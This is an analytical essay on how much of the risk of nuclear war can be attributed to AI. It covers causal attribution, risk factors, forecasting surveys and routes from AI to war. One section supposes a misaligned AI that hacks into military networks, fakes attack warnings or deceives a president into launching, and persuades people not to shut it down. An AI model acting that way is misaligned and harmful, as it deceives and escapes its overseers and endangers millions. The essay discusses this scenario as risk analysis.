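# How Much of the Risk of Nuclear War Should Be Attributed to AI

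## Why it is hard to say which risk a nuclear war belongs to

Attributing nuclear risk to artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much of the chance of a nuclear war exists because of AI. Nuclear weapons would cause the deaths in such a war, and states built them without AI's help. But AI can make a war more likely by intensifying a rivalry between states, shortening the time leaders have to decide, or exposing the weapons a state relies on for retaliation. Researchers who study catastrophic risks and funders who pay to reduce them therefore disagree about how to classify a nuclear war. Some count it as a risk from nuclear weapons, others as a risk from AI or from war between great powers, and some count it in several categories.

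Suppose two great powers, one with a large nuclear arsenal and one with a much smaller one, race to bring AI into their armed forces. The larger power builds software that combines data from satellite images, radar and undersea sensors, and its forces become good at finding mobile missile launchers and submarines. Generals in the smaller power begin to doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Then a dispute over an island turns into a naval battle. On the fourth day, the larger power's drones destroy a radar station used to detect both aircraft and nuclear missiles. The smaller power's leader thinks this is the start of an attack on the country's nuclear weapons and orders a launch before they can be destroyed.

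*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the steps in this invented story. They define nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict until it crosses a threshold that one side considers critical and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. AI that helps to locate launchers and submarines can put a state under pressure to fire first in a crisis, and the danger grows where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, radars or command posts. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term but think smaller ones may not, so the story gives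 the frightened side the smaller arsenal.

No AI system launches a weapon in the island war. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, complains that researchers and policymakers fixate on a machine launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. The island war is one of these more realistic threats, which is why it is hard to classify. It looks like nuclear risk because nuclear weapons killed the victims. It also looks like AI risk, because the smaller power's leader would have had less to fear without the AI race, and like war risk, because that fear would not have led to war without the quarrel over the island. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that people can no longer understand or govern the dangers of AI and of nuclear war in isolation. That may well be right as advice to governments,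 but a forecaster who estimates the two risks separately still has to decide where to count this war.

### Four outcomes that share a name

Part of the confusion would exist even without AI, because published estimates of "nuclear risk" refer to different events, four of which need to be distinguished.

"Nuclear use" means any hostile detonation, including a single weapon on a battlefield or a terrorist's bomb. In a nuclear war, states fight each other and at least one uses nuclear weapons. A global catastrophe, in the sense most common in this literature, kills at least 10% of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

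These levels are enormously far apart. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament where 169 people forecast a range of disasters. Some were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers avoided the words "nuclear war" so that nobody would have to decide which uses of a weapon amount to a war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about a different threshold.

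| What the forecasters had to predict | Superforecasters (median) | Nuclear experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in one event, by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, before 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.02% |

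The second row is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from the later survey and covers fifteen more years. The experts' 4.5% in the first row is based on only four responses. For 2030, the superforecasters gave a global catastrophe one-eighth the probability of a single deadly use, and near-extinction 1/500 the probability of a global catastrophe. Definitions of "catastrophe" also differ. Williams and colleagues use the word for 10 million deaths, while the tournament's threshold is a tenth of humanity, about eighty times as many.

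AI's share of the risk can differ between levels of severity. In an invented example, AI raises the chance of any nuclear use this century from 16% to 20%, and the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 4%. AI then accounts for a fifth of the probability of nuclear use but half of the probability of catastrophe. The two shares would be equal if AI raised the probability of every kind of nuclear war by the same proportion, but here it raises the probability of catastrophic wars proportionally more.

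There is reason to expect that it does, though the direction is unclear. Software that hurries decisions is most dangerous where forces stand ready to launch within minutes, as some Russian and American ones do, and those two states could fight the largest war. Software that finds hidden launchers threatens small arsenals first, and a war between small arsenals might stay far below the 10% line. But some teams in the 2022 tournament thought that even an exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Others doubted that a global nuclear war would do so. Whether a war would cause extinction depends largely on whether people in places that nobody would target, such as remote Pacific islands, could survive the aftermath, and an AI system that helped to start the war may have no effect on that.

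So "what share of nuclear risk is due to AI?" has no answer until someone names the outcome.

### What it means to raise a risk

Another difficulty is establishing that one event would happen because of another. Forecasters usually express a link between two events as a conditional probability, the chance of one given the other. For example, the median expert in Williams and colleagues' study gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 and a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and would roughly double the first figure if the invasion took place. For one person who held exactly these views, the probability of catastrophe would be 10% given an invasion and about 3.3% given no invasion, since a quarter of 10% and three quarters of 3.3% add up to 5%.

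Preventing the invasion would not necessarily bring the risk down to 3.3%. If we heard that an invasion had happened, we would also learn about the conditions behind it, perhaps that leaders in Beijing accept large gambles or that American deterrence had already failed. Stopping the fleet would change neither of these. Observing something means learning that it is so and revising every related belief, whereas intervening means making it so without changing its earlier causes.

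Nuclear war can be more common in futures with a military AI race even if the race has no effect on the risk of war. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, half are tense and half are calm. War breaks out in 10% of the tense futures and 2% of the calm ones, which makes 60 wars in all. Because tension drives arms races, governments race for military AI in 400 of the tense futures but only 100 of the calm ones. The race itself has no effect on whether war breaks out. War still occurs in 8.4% of the futures with a race (42 of 500) and 3.6% of those without one (18 of 500), so the race appears to more than double the risk. A treaty that ended the race everywhere but left the tension unchanged would prevent none of the 60 wars.

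To estimate AI's share of nuclear risk, we need to know how many wars removing AI would prevent. That is the effect of an intervention, but most of the available figures are conditional probabilities, and even careful people can easily confuse the two. Williams and colleagues came closer to estimating the effects of interventions when they asked experts about policies. The median expert thought that a secure crisis network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and that six such measures together would halve it. But they also framed these questions as the probability conditional on the policy's adoption, and rivals that agree on a crisis network probably already have better relations, which could account for some of the lower risk.

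The idea of an intervention also makes the distinction between direct risks and risk factors precise. A direct risk is a threat that itself inflicts the catastrophe, as an asteroid or a nuclear arsenal can. A risk factor raises the probability of a catastrophe that something else inflicts, and its contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall if an intervention removed it. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines pressing a button that removes all chance of great-power war, meaning direct war between the strongest states. He guesses that total existential risk over the coming century would fall by about a tenth. If the chance of catastrophe from all causes were 10%, and pressing the button lowered it to 9%, great-power war would contribute one percentage point as a risk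 factor without being listed as a direct risk.

In the island story the weapons are the direct risk, and both AI and great-power war are risk factors. But AI is hard to classify because it is also on the list of direct risks. Many researchers use "AI risk" for the danger that an advanced system escapes human control and destroys humanity by its own actions. Even this danger overlaps with nuclear risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with the organisers, records that teams named nuclear weapons among the means such a system might use.

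### Who asks, and what stands in the way

The people who most want an answer compare causes by the size of each risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from superhuman AI with the risks from other sources to judge whether delaying it would make humanity safer overall. Ord, talking to Wiblin and colleagues, describes rating a cause by its importance, its tractability and how much others neglect it, with importance measured in percentage points of existential risk. On that method, counting the island war under one risk rather than another changes the case for how much money each cause should get.

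The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on such dangers. AI received the largest allocation in every case but one. The exception was the $50 billion question after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear risk first. Hadshar reports that the same superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Which risk looks bigger therefore depends on whether the comparison is of catastrophe or extinction, and also on under which risk the forecasters counted wars that AI helped to cause.

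In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, first from AI and then from any cause. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI; if it is slow, about 30%. Respondents who attributed a high share to AI wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one that doesn't involve it. Those who attributed a low share rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the island war, including how likely it is and how it would unfold, and still disagree about whether to attribute it to AI.

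Three problems make it hard to turn such a disagreement into a usable number. The first is choosing a comparison world. "Without AI" might mean that AI progress stops today, that armies never adopt AI, or only that AI stays out of nuclear command. Each of these counterfactual baselines removes a different set of wars. Even the "slow progress" future in the 2026 survey includes AI that capably assists human workers, so comparing the rapid and slow futures measures the effect of more AI versus less and gives little information about the effect of AI versus none.

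Joint causation is a harder problem, because describing the baseline better does not remove it. In the island story, removing either the AI race or the quarrel would prevent the launch. The whole war can therefore be attributed to either cause, and no further fact about the war will settle how to split it between them. Ord makes the same point about risk factors in general, noting that their contributions overlap and so need not add up to one.

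Estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk can also count the same war twice. A forecaster asked about nuclear risk will include the island war, since nuclear weapons killed the victims. Asked about AI risk, the same forecaster may include it again, since AI helped to cause it. Both answers are defensible, but they should not be added together. A 2026 survey of experts on AI dangers, reported by MIT Sloan, warned against combining its separate probabilities into one overall figure, because its categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

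## How a risk factor is defined and measured

Researchers who study the global burden of disease can divide the world's ill health by condition, so that each case counts as cancer, heart disease or something else. They can also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking causes several diseases, so that total includes cases from several conditions. Ord worked on global health before he turned to existential risk, and he applied this approach in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The book treats asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war like the diseases, and great-power war like smoking.

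EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry on a website about doing good effectively, uses the book's term "security factor" for anything that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, the opposite of a risk factor. Anything that raises the probability, however slightly, counts as a risk factor, so the definition needs a measure of how much each factor raises it.

### The button test

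Ord's measure is the imaginary button that abolishes great-power war. Let X be an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years and F the factor in question. Then:

contribution of F = P(X with F at its status quo level) − P(X with F at its minimum level)

The status quo level is the current threat of great-power war, and the minimum is no chance of such a war. For a factor that nobody could eliminate, such as distrust between governments, the minimum would be the lowest level anyone could reach.

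Ord puts total existential risk over the century at one in six, or 16.7%. If eliminating great-power war would cut that by a tenth, to 15%, then great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. New Space Economy, a news site that lists the book's estimates, gives his figure for nuclear war as 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. By these estimates, great-power war contributes about seventeen times as much existential risk as nuclear war.

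Even if the button removed all of the nuclear risk, that would explain only 0.1 of the 1.7 points, although nuclear weapons are the obvious reason to fear a great-power war. The rest has to come from larger risks. Ord's two largest are unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human aims (1 in 10), and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He told Wiblin and colleagues that a world without the threat of great-power war would have more international cooperation and build fewer weapons, which would help with all the other dangers.

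A factor that makes a big risk slightly worse can matter more than one that doubles a small risk. Ord applied the same reasoning to climate change. He gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, but guesses that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, because it uses up governments' capacity to deal with other problems. If that strain made the risk from AI a tenth higher, bringing it to 10%, climate change would account for about 0.9 percentage points of it.

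We therefore can't use Ord's 1.7 points to estimate how much great-power war adds to the chance of *nuclear* war. For that estimate, X has to be nuclear war, and great-power war's contribution would surely be much bigger relative to the total. The formula works for any outcome and any factor. If X is nuclear war and F is AI, it gives the percentage points that AI adds to the chance of nuclear war. Dividing those points by the total chance of nuclear war gives AI's attributable share.

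In the book, Ord instead asks how much existential risk would disappear "if you knew that" the great powers would stay at peace. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes the passage. The answer would be a conditional probability, like the forecasts about an invasion of Taiwan, so it would reflect the effects of peace and also anything else we could infer from knowing there would be peace. The button in the interview changes only whether the war happens, which makes it the better test of whether war causes the risk.

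In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) drew a similar distinction, between causal and evidential changes in risk. Efforts to cut carbon emissions reduced the climate risk, whereas research on how strongly temperature responds to emissions showed that the risk had been smaller all along. Ord also judged that the danger of nuclear war had grown since the book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The invasion could have changed the nuclear risk in both ways. It created new occasions for escalation, and it also showed how large a gamble one nuclear-armed government had been willing to take. Only the new occasions would count in a button test.

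Even the button leaves open whether it removes only the war or the fear of war as well. According to the passages in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord thinks that the threat of great-power war drove most of the existential risk of the last century. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons because they thought they might. A button that prevented war but not the preparations for it would have left those arsenals in place. Ord evidently means a button that removes the fear too, since he expects cooperation and fewer weapons to lower the risk.

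The figure of a tenth is still a guess. The same reading notes list the great-power-war estimate among the claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though they describe some of these claims as intuitively plausible. According to the notes, it also isn't clear how to measure a causal effect on an event with little or no precedent. This problem affects every estimate of this kind, including any for AI.

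### Why the contributions overlap

Each of Ord's buttons has its stated effect only if nobody has pressed another one first. Using his totals, suppose that 1 of the 1.7 percentage points attributed to great-power war comes from its effect on AI risk, perhaps because rival governments rush unsafe systems into use. This split is invented, but any other would lead to the same conclusion.

| Buttons pressed | Total risk | Fall |
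|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | – |
| Great-power war | 15.0% | 1.7 points |
| Unaligned AI | 6.7% | 10 points |
| Both | 6.0% | 10.7 points |

The falls from pressing each button separately add up to 11.7 points, but pressing both removes only 10.7. The 1-point difference is the risk of an AI catastrophe that rivalry would cause. Either button removes that risk, so the sum counts it twice. Both separate figures are correct, because each measures the effect of changing one thing in the world as it is, but they can't simply be added when the causes work together.

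Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people in his field admired anyone who worked on asteroids, a risk far below 1%, but didn't see someone easing tensions between China and America as one of their own. Measuring risk factors on the same scale as direct risks corrects this. But Ord also thought his idea could do harm. Education and prosperity are probably security factors too, so people who notice this can describe almost any worthwhile job as work on existential risk. They may end up working on a factor that is small, or on one that is large but depends on so many things that their own effort hardly changes it. Rivalry between great powers is plausibly of the second kind, since it depends on trade, elections and the temperament of individual leaders as well as on AI.

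### A model of great-power war

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to break the contribution of great-power conflict into steps. He counted the United States, China, India and Russia as the great powers, and estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between them by 2100 and a 10% chance of one deadlier than the Second World War. He also described three ways their rivalry could lead to an existential catastrophe.

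Tension can do damage without any fighting, because hostile governments cooperate less on shared dangers and hurry to develop new weapons. Clare left this effect out of his calculation because he was too unsure how large it was, or even whether it raised or lowered the risk, since they might also build better defences.

War can directly cause a catastrophe that ends civilisation for good, either with nuclear weapons or with weapons that nobody has invented yet. One researcher started from another's estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. He lowered it to about 5% because scientists dispute the underlying climate research. The chance of catastrophe is lower still, because a severe winter might not end civilisation permanently.

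War can also leave the survivors in a worse position. A victor might take over the world and fix its own values permanently. Clare thought that, given a war, this had a 1% chance of happening and a 1% chance of lasting, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. He put the chance that a second disaster would wipe out a weakened humanity at about 1 in 10,000 as well.

New weapons dominate the result. Clare estimated three steps, separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one.

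| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| States develop a transformative new weapon | above 50% | above 50% |
| Someone uses it, by design or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

He concluded that great-power war carries a 1–2% existential risk before 2100, and that over 99% of the risk in the model comes through future weapons technology. All other routes combined, including nuclear war, therefore add at most 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, which is a fifth of Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone.

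Some of the risk in such a model would remain even if the great powers stayed at peace. For example, values from within each range could give a 60% chance that states develop the weapon, a 50% chance of use in a war and 15% without one, and a 10% chance that use is catastrophic in a war and 5% otherwise. The chance of catastrophe is then 3% in a century with a great-power war (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1) and 0.45% in a century without one (0.6 × 0.15 × 0.05). Weighting these by Clare's 35% chance of a war and 65% chance of none gives a total of about 1.34%, which is within his range. Removing the war would leave the 0.45%, so war contributes 0.89 points, about two thirds of the total, and the weapons account for the remaining third with or without a war.

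Clare noted that his result agreed well with Ord's. This agreement is not very reassuring, because Ord's reasoning relies heavily on cooperation, which belongs to the category Clare left out, and Clare's total depends on weapons he found hard to imagine. Given a war, Clare's ranges also imply a chance of catastrophe through new weapons of anywhere from 0.075% to 17.5%, which is far wider than "1–2%" suggests. He said he expected further research to change some of his inputs tenfold.

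Clare said a key question was how much of this risk AI development accounts for. If nearly all the risk comes from future weapons, and AI turns out to be the most dangerous of them or the tool for designing them, then most of the risk from great-power war in his model is also risk from AI. He had no firm view about which technologies mattered most. At the time he didn't think military AI amounted to an arms race, and cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. He added that rising tension could change this.

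Several of the academics Clare consulted objected that the model's arrows run only one way, from rivalry to weapons to catastrophe, when new weapons also make rivalry worse. They also said the model left out some important actors, since a small state might build a terrible weapon, or a regional quarrel might draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Clare accepted that the model was incomplete, but thought most of the risk came from the great powers' dealings with one another.

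The complaint about one-way arrows matters most for AI. In Clare's chain, a technology can enter only at the end, as a weapon that someone uses. In the island war, AI contributes at the beginning, by making a government doubt that its missiles would survive, and the weapons that kill people are old ones. A model without an arrow from technology back to rivalry attributes none of the risk of such a war to AI.

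### Whether risks and risk factors really differ

Some people doubt that there is any real distinction between a risk and a risk factor. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion that uses "x-risk" as short for existential risk, opens with a mathematical objection. Suppose that a factor Y raises the probability of a risk X:

P(X given Y) > P(X)

Multiplying both sides by P(Y) gives P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y). Dividing by P(X) then gives:

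P(Y given X) > P(Y)

So if Y is a risk factor for X, X is also a risk factor for Y. The thousand imagined futures described earlier are an example. War broke out in 6% of all the futures and in 8.4% of those with an AI race. A race occurred in 50% of all the futures and in 70% of those with a war (42 of 60). Judged by these probabilities alone, nuclear war is a risk factor for an AI race that came before it.

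A reply in the same discussion appeals to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Newton's equation F = ma also reads equally well in both directions, but pushing a sofa causes it to move, and the direction of causation comes from a person's ability to manipulate the push. In the island war, a treaty against military AI might have prevented the launch, while shooting down the missiles would not have undone the race. In the thousand futures, the race and the war have a common cause, so manipulating either would not change the other. Raising a probability is therefore symmetric, but raising it *by intervention* is not. This answers the mathematical objection, provided that "raises the probability" in the definition of a risk factor means raising it by intervention, as with the button.

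It doesn't answer the other argument in that discussion, which is that one thing can be both a risk and a factor. If a pandemic killed much of humanity and a war then destroyed what was left of civilisation, the war would complete the collapse, even though people usually list pandemics as risks and war as a factor. Intervention can't settle which is the risk and which is the factor, because preventing either would prevent the collapse. The same holds for the island war, where removing either the nuclear arsenals or the AI race would have saved the victims.

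In a slow collapse with many causes, it may be unclear which cause inflicts the catastrophe and so counts as the direct risk. The reply makes a concession here too, suggesting that people call something a factor relative to the problem they are working on. For example, someone trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan would treat bioterrorism as an outside factor, though lists of existential risks usually include it.

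Nuclear war is also both a risk and a risk factor. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a contest in criticising influential texts, imagines two people arguing over priorities. One puts AI first because its probability is highest and it may give no warning. The other puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner, and because a nuclear exchange that humanity survived would leave it more exposed to other dangers. The critique objects that Ord gives no rule for combining such considerations. The button test combines two of them, since the fall in total risk from removing nuclear war this century includes both the catastrophes it would inflict and the later ones it would make more likely. The test does not measure how soon a danger might arrive or whether it would come with a warning.

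The distinction therefore helps describe how a catastrophe happens, but it has no bearing on how large a contribution is. Some definitions drop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk source", taken from an existing standard, for an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". Nuclear weapons, AI and great-power rivalry would all be risk sources under this definition.

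### AI as both

Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues how he reached his 10% estimate for AI as a direct risk. He gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he does not seem to define "unaligned AI" exactly and offers no other estimate for AI. The 10% doesn't show how much risk, if any, he would assign to AI as a factor in other catastrophes.

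Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI which already exists or is close to deployment can raise existential risk without anything like human-level intelligence. Their definition of a risk factor includes anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe.

One graph places present-day AI on one side, the established existential risks on the other, and AI's social and political effects in between. In this graph, AI affects the risk of nuclear war through relations between states. An AI arms race between two nuclear powers heightens tension, and if the competition turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. Cyber operations also affect these relations, for instance when one state gets better at reading its rival's secrets or guarding its own. In causal analysis, the relationship between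 the states is a mediator, so a government could reduce AI's contribution to nuclear risk either by limiting the technology or by keeping the relationship stable in spite of it.

In the graph, tension between states acts on five of the six sources of existential risk, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively single it out as a priority for research. But they acknowledge that the number of arrows doesn't show how strong the effects are. They also chose to say little about AI's benefits, which matter for measuring its contribution because removing AI would remove them too. Suppose that military AI adds 3 points to the chance of nuclear war by exposing missile launchers and takes away 1 by catching false alarms. Its contribution is then 2 points. If catching false alarms lowered the risk by more than exposing launchers raised it, AI would be a security factor for nuclear war, however many harmful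 pathways there were. The paper makes a good case that such pathways exist, but it doesn't show that AI raises the risk overall.

In their graph, AI is also a risk factor for the direct risk that AI poses. Competition over today's systems may encourage developers to skimp on safety, and if that habit lasts, a later and far more capable system may be more likely to escape control.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between a "decisive" and an "accumulative" hypothesis. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI weaken economies, governments and public trust over the years, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

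Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed shared standards of truth, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

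Those wars do much of the final damage, and under Ord's scheme they would count as the direct risk or as another factor, with AI as a more remote cause. Kasirzadeh calls the entire sequence an AI existential risk. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the economies it disrupted recovered.

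Other writers also use broad definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term "existential AI risk" to any "AI-mediated" outcome that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would count if it were severe enough.

These choices of label can greatly change a table of risks without changing the result of the button test. Suppose that total existential risk this century is 12% and would be 3% if AI disappeared, so the button would remove nine percentage points. Suppose also that eight of those points come from systems that escape human control and one from wars and pandemics that AI made more likely. Someone who follows Ord would list eight points under AI and the other one under nuclear weapons and disease, with a note that AI is a factor in it. Someone who follows Kasirzadeh might list all nine under AI.

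## Which routes from AI to nuclear war count as AI risk

Whether a nuclear war counts as AI risk depends on what AI did in the events leading up to it and on the rule used to identify its cause. Under the but-for test, a war counts if it would not have happened, or would have been very unlikely, without AI. Under a last-cause rule, it counts only if an AI system, rather than a person, made the final decision before the launch. Most writers apply neither rule strictly, so it also helps to look at what people who study these dangers call AI risk.

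The island war is AI risk under the but-for test but not under the last-cause rule, because the smaller power's leader gave the order. These tests give different results for other wars. The five kinds of war below are ordered by how directly AI contributes to them, from most to least, not by how likely or frightening they are.

### An AI system with aims of its own

Suppose developers train a capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and nobody notices. The system gains access to military networks, and a nuclear war would serve its goals, perhaps by removing the people who could shut it down. It then breaks into a launch system, or fakes the signs of an attack so that a government launches. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the abilities it would need, including hacking into critical systems and persuading people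 to leave it running. The main human decisions come early, when people choose to build the system and connect it to important networks.

If an AI system deliberately caused a nuclear war, almost everyone would call that AI risk, and it would pass the but-for test. Under the last-cause rule, however, the war is AI risk if the system launches the missiles itself but not if it tricks a president into launching them, because then a person made the final decision. The system, its aims and the number of deaths could be identical in both cases, which is a good reason not to rely on the last-cause rule alone.

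### Mistakes in warning and advice

An AI model in an early-warning system could mistake a harmless signal for incoming missiles. An officer could then report an attack, and a leader with only minutes to respond could order a launch. Either of them could prevent the launch by doubting the alarm. *What happens if AI goes nuclear* (Messmer, 2025) describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted an alarm in September 1983, when a warning system misread sunlight passing through clouds as five American missiles. Petrov thought that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new, so he did not report an attack.

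The 1983 alarm happened without modern AI, as did many others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures from a 1986 study showing that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. To apply the but-for test, we therefore have to ask whether the older system would have made the same mistake. Suppose the older system would raise ten dangerous false alarms in a decade, and an AI system would raise four, all different from those ten. A war that began with one of the four would not have happened without AI, even though AI had cut the number of dangerous false alarms by 60% and made wars of that kind rarer.

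Bad advice from an AI system can have the same effect as a false alarm. SIPRI's researchers divide military decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that recommend an action. Even one that only describes a situation can push a commander towards escalation by the way it presents information, and people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without checking it. The researchers think AI affects escalation more by making it harder for people to use their judgement than by removing them from the process. China and India usually store their warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, so they would have longer to discover an error than Russia or the United States.

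In all these cases a person still decides to launch. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, put language models in charge during simulated nuclear crises, and they resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer, who wrote the AI Frontiers commentary against the fixation on machines launching weapons, doubts that any government would give a model this power, because opponents could manipulate its inputs and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. The American defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer's main argument, though, is that leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing. A study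 of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This is convincing for most governments today, but it may not hold for every nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. States also have a strategic motive to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments suggesting that an automated nuclear threat may be more credible because people have less control over it. Only slightly more than half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control.

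### Fear of losing the arsenal

A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. If two rivals both have one, a first strike by either would be suicidal, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours. AI can weaken this protection, as it did in the island war by exposing launchers and submarines. The threatened side puts its forces on higher alert, and in a crisis its leader has to decide whether to launch early. Edward Geist, a nuclear-security specialist at the research organisation RAND, said in a 2018 World Economic Forum article that autonomous systems can undermine stability without killing people.

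Experts disagree about how real the vulnerability would be. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, allowing the leading state to build enough to make a disarming strike realistic. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview that Rodriguez conducted and summarised, accept that AI would help with targeting but think physics and countermeasures would limit how much.

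A leader who wrongly believes that AI has found the submarines may launch just as early as one who is right. This complicates the but-for test, because removing the software would not prevent a war caused by a false rumour about it. For the test, "without AI" has to mean a world with neither the capability nor leaders' belief in it.

AI is also rarely the only reason for the fear. SIPRI's researchers think that China is expanding its arsenal partly because of advanced American conventional weapons, which already threaten its missiles and will probably become more autonomous. If those weapons would have frightened a government into launching even without AI, the war doesn't count as AI risk under the but-for test.

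### Races and preventive wars

Competition over AI can also lead to war even if AI doesn't threaten any state's missiles. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) considers a period when AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster than before. Peace could then break down because no peaceful arrangement is in every side's interest to keep, which the essay calls fundamental instability. For example, one state may be about to outmatch everyone else and have no credible way to promise that it won't use its lead to dominate them. A rival that expects to be dominated may prefer to fight while it still can.

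The other danger in the essay is failure to navigate, in which an acceptable peace exists but leaders don't reach it because they misjudge how strong each side is, hold out for better terms or refuse to give up any sovereignty. A war of this kind could pass two but-for tests, since either slower AI progress or better diplomacy would have prevented it. Under fundamental instability, diplomacy would have been much less able to prevent war.

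The most direct version is a preventive war, in which the crucial human decision is to attack first. A government learns that its rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and sabotages or bombs the rival's data centres. The rival retaliates, and the fighting escalates until one side uses nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share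 of the world's advanced chips and its status is in dispute.

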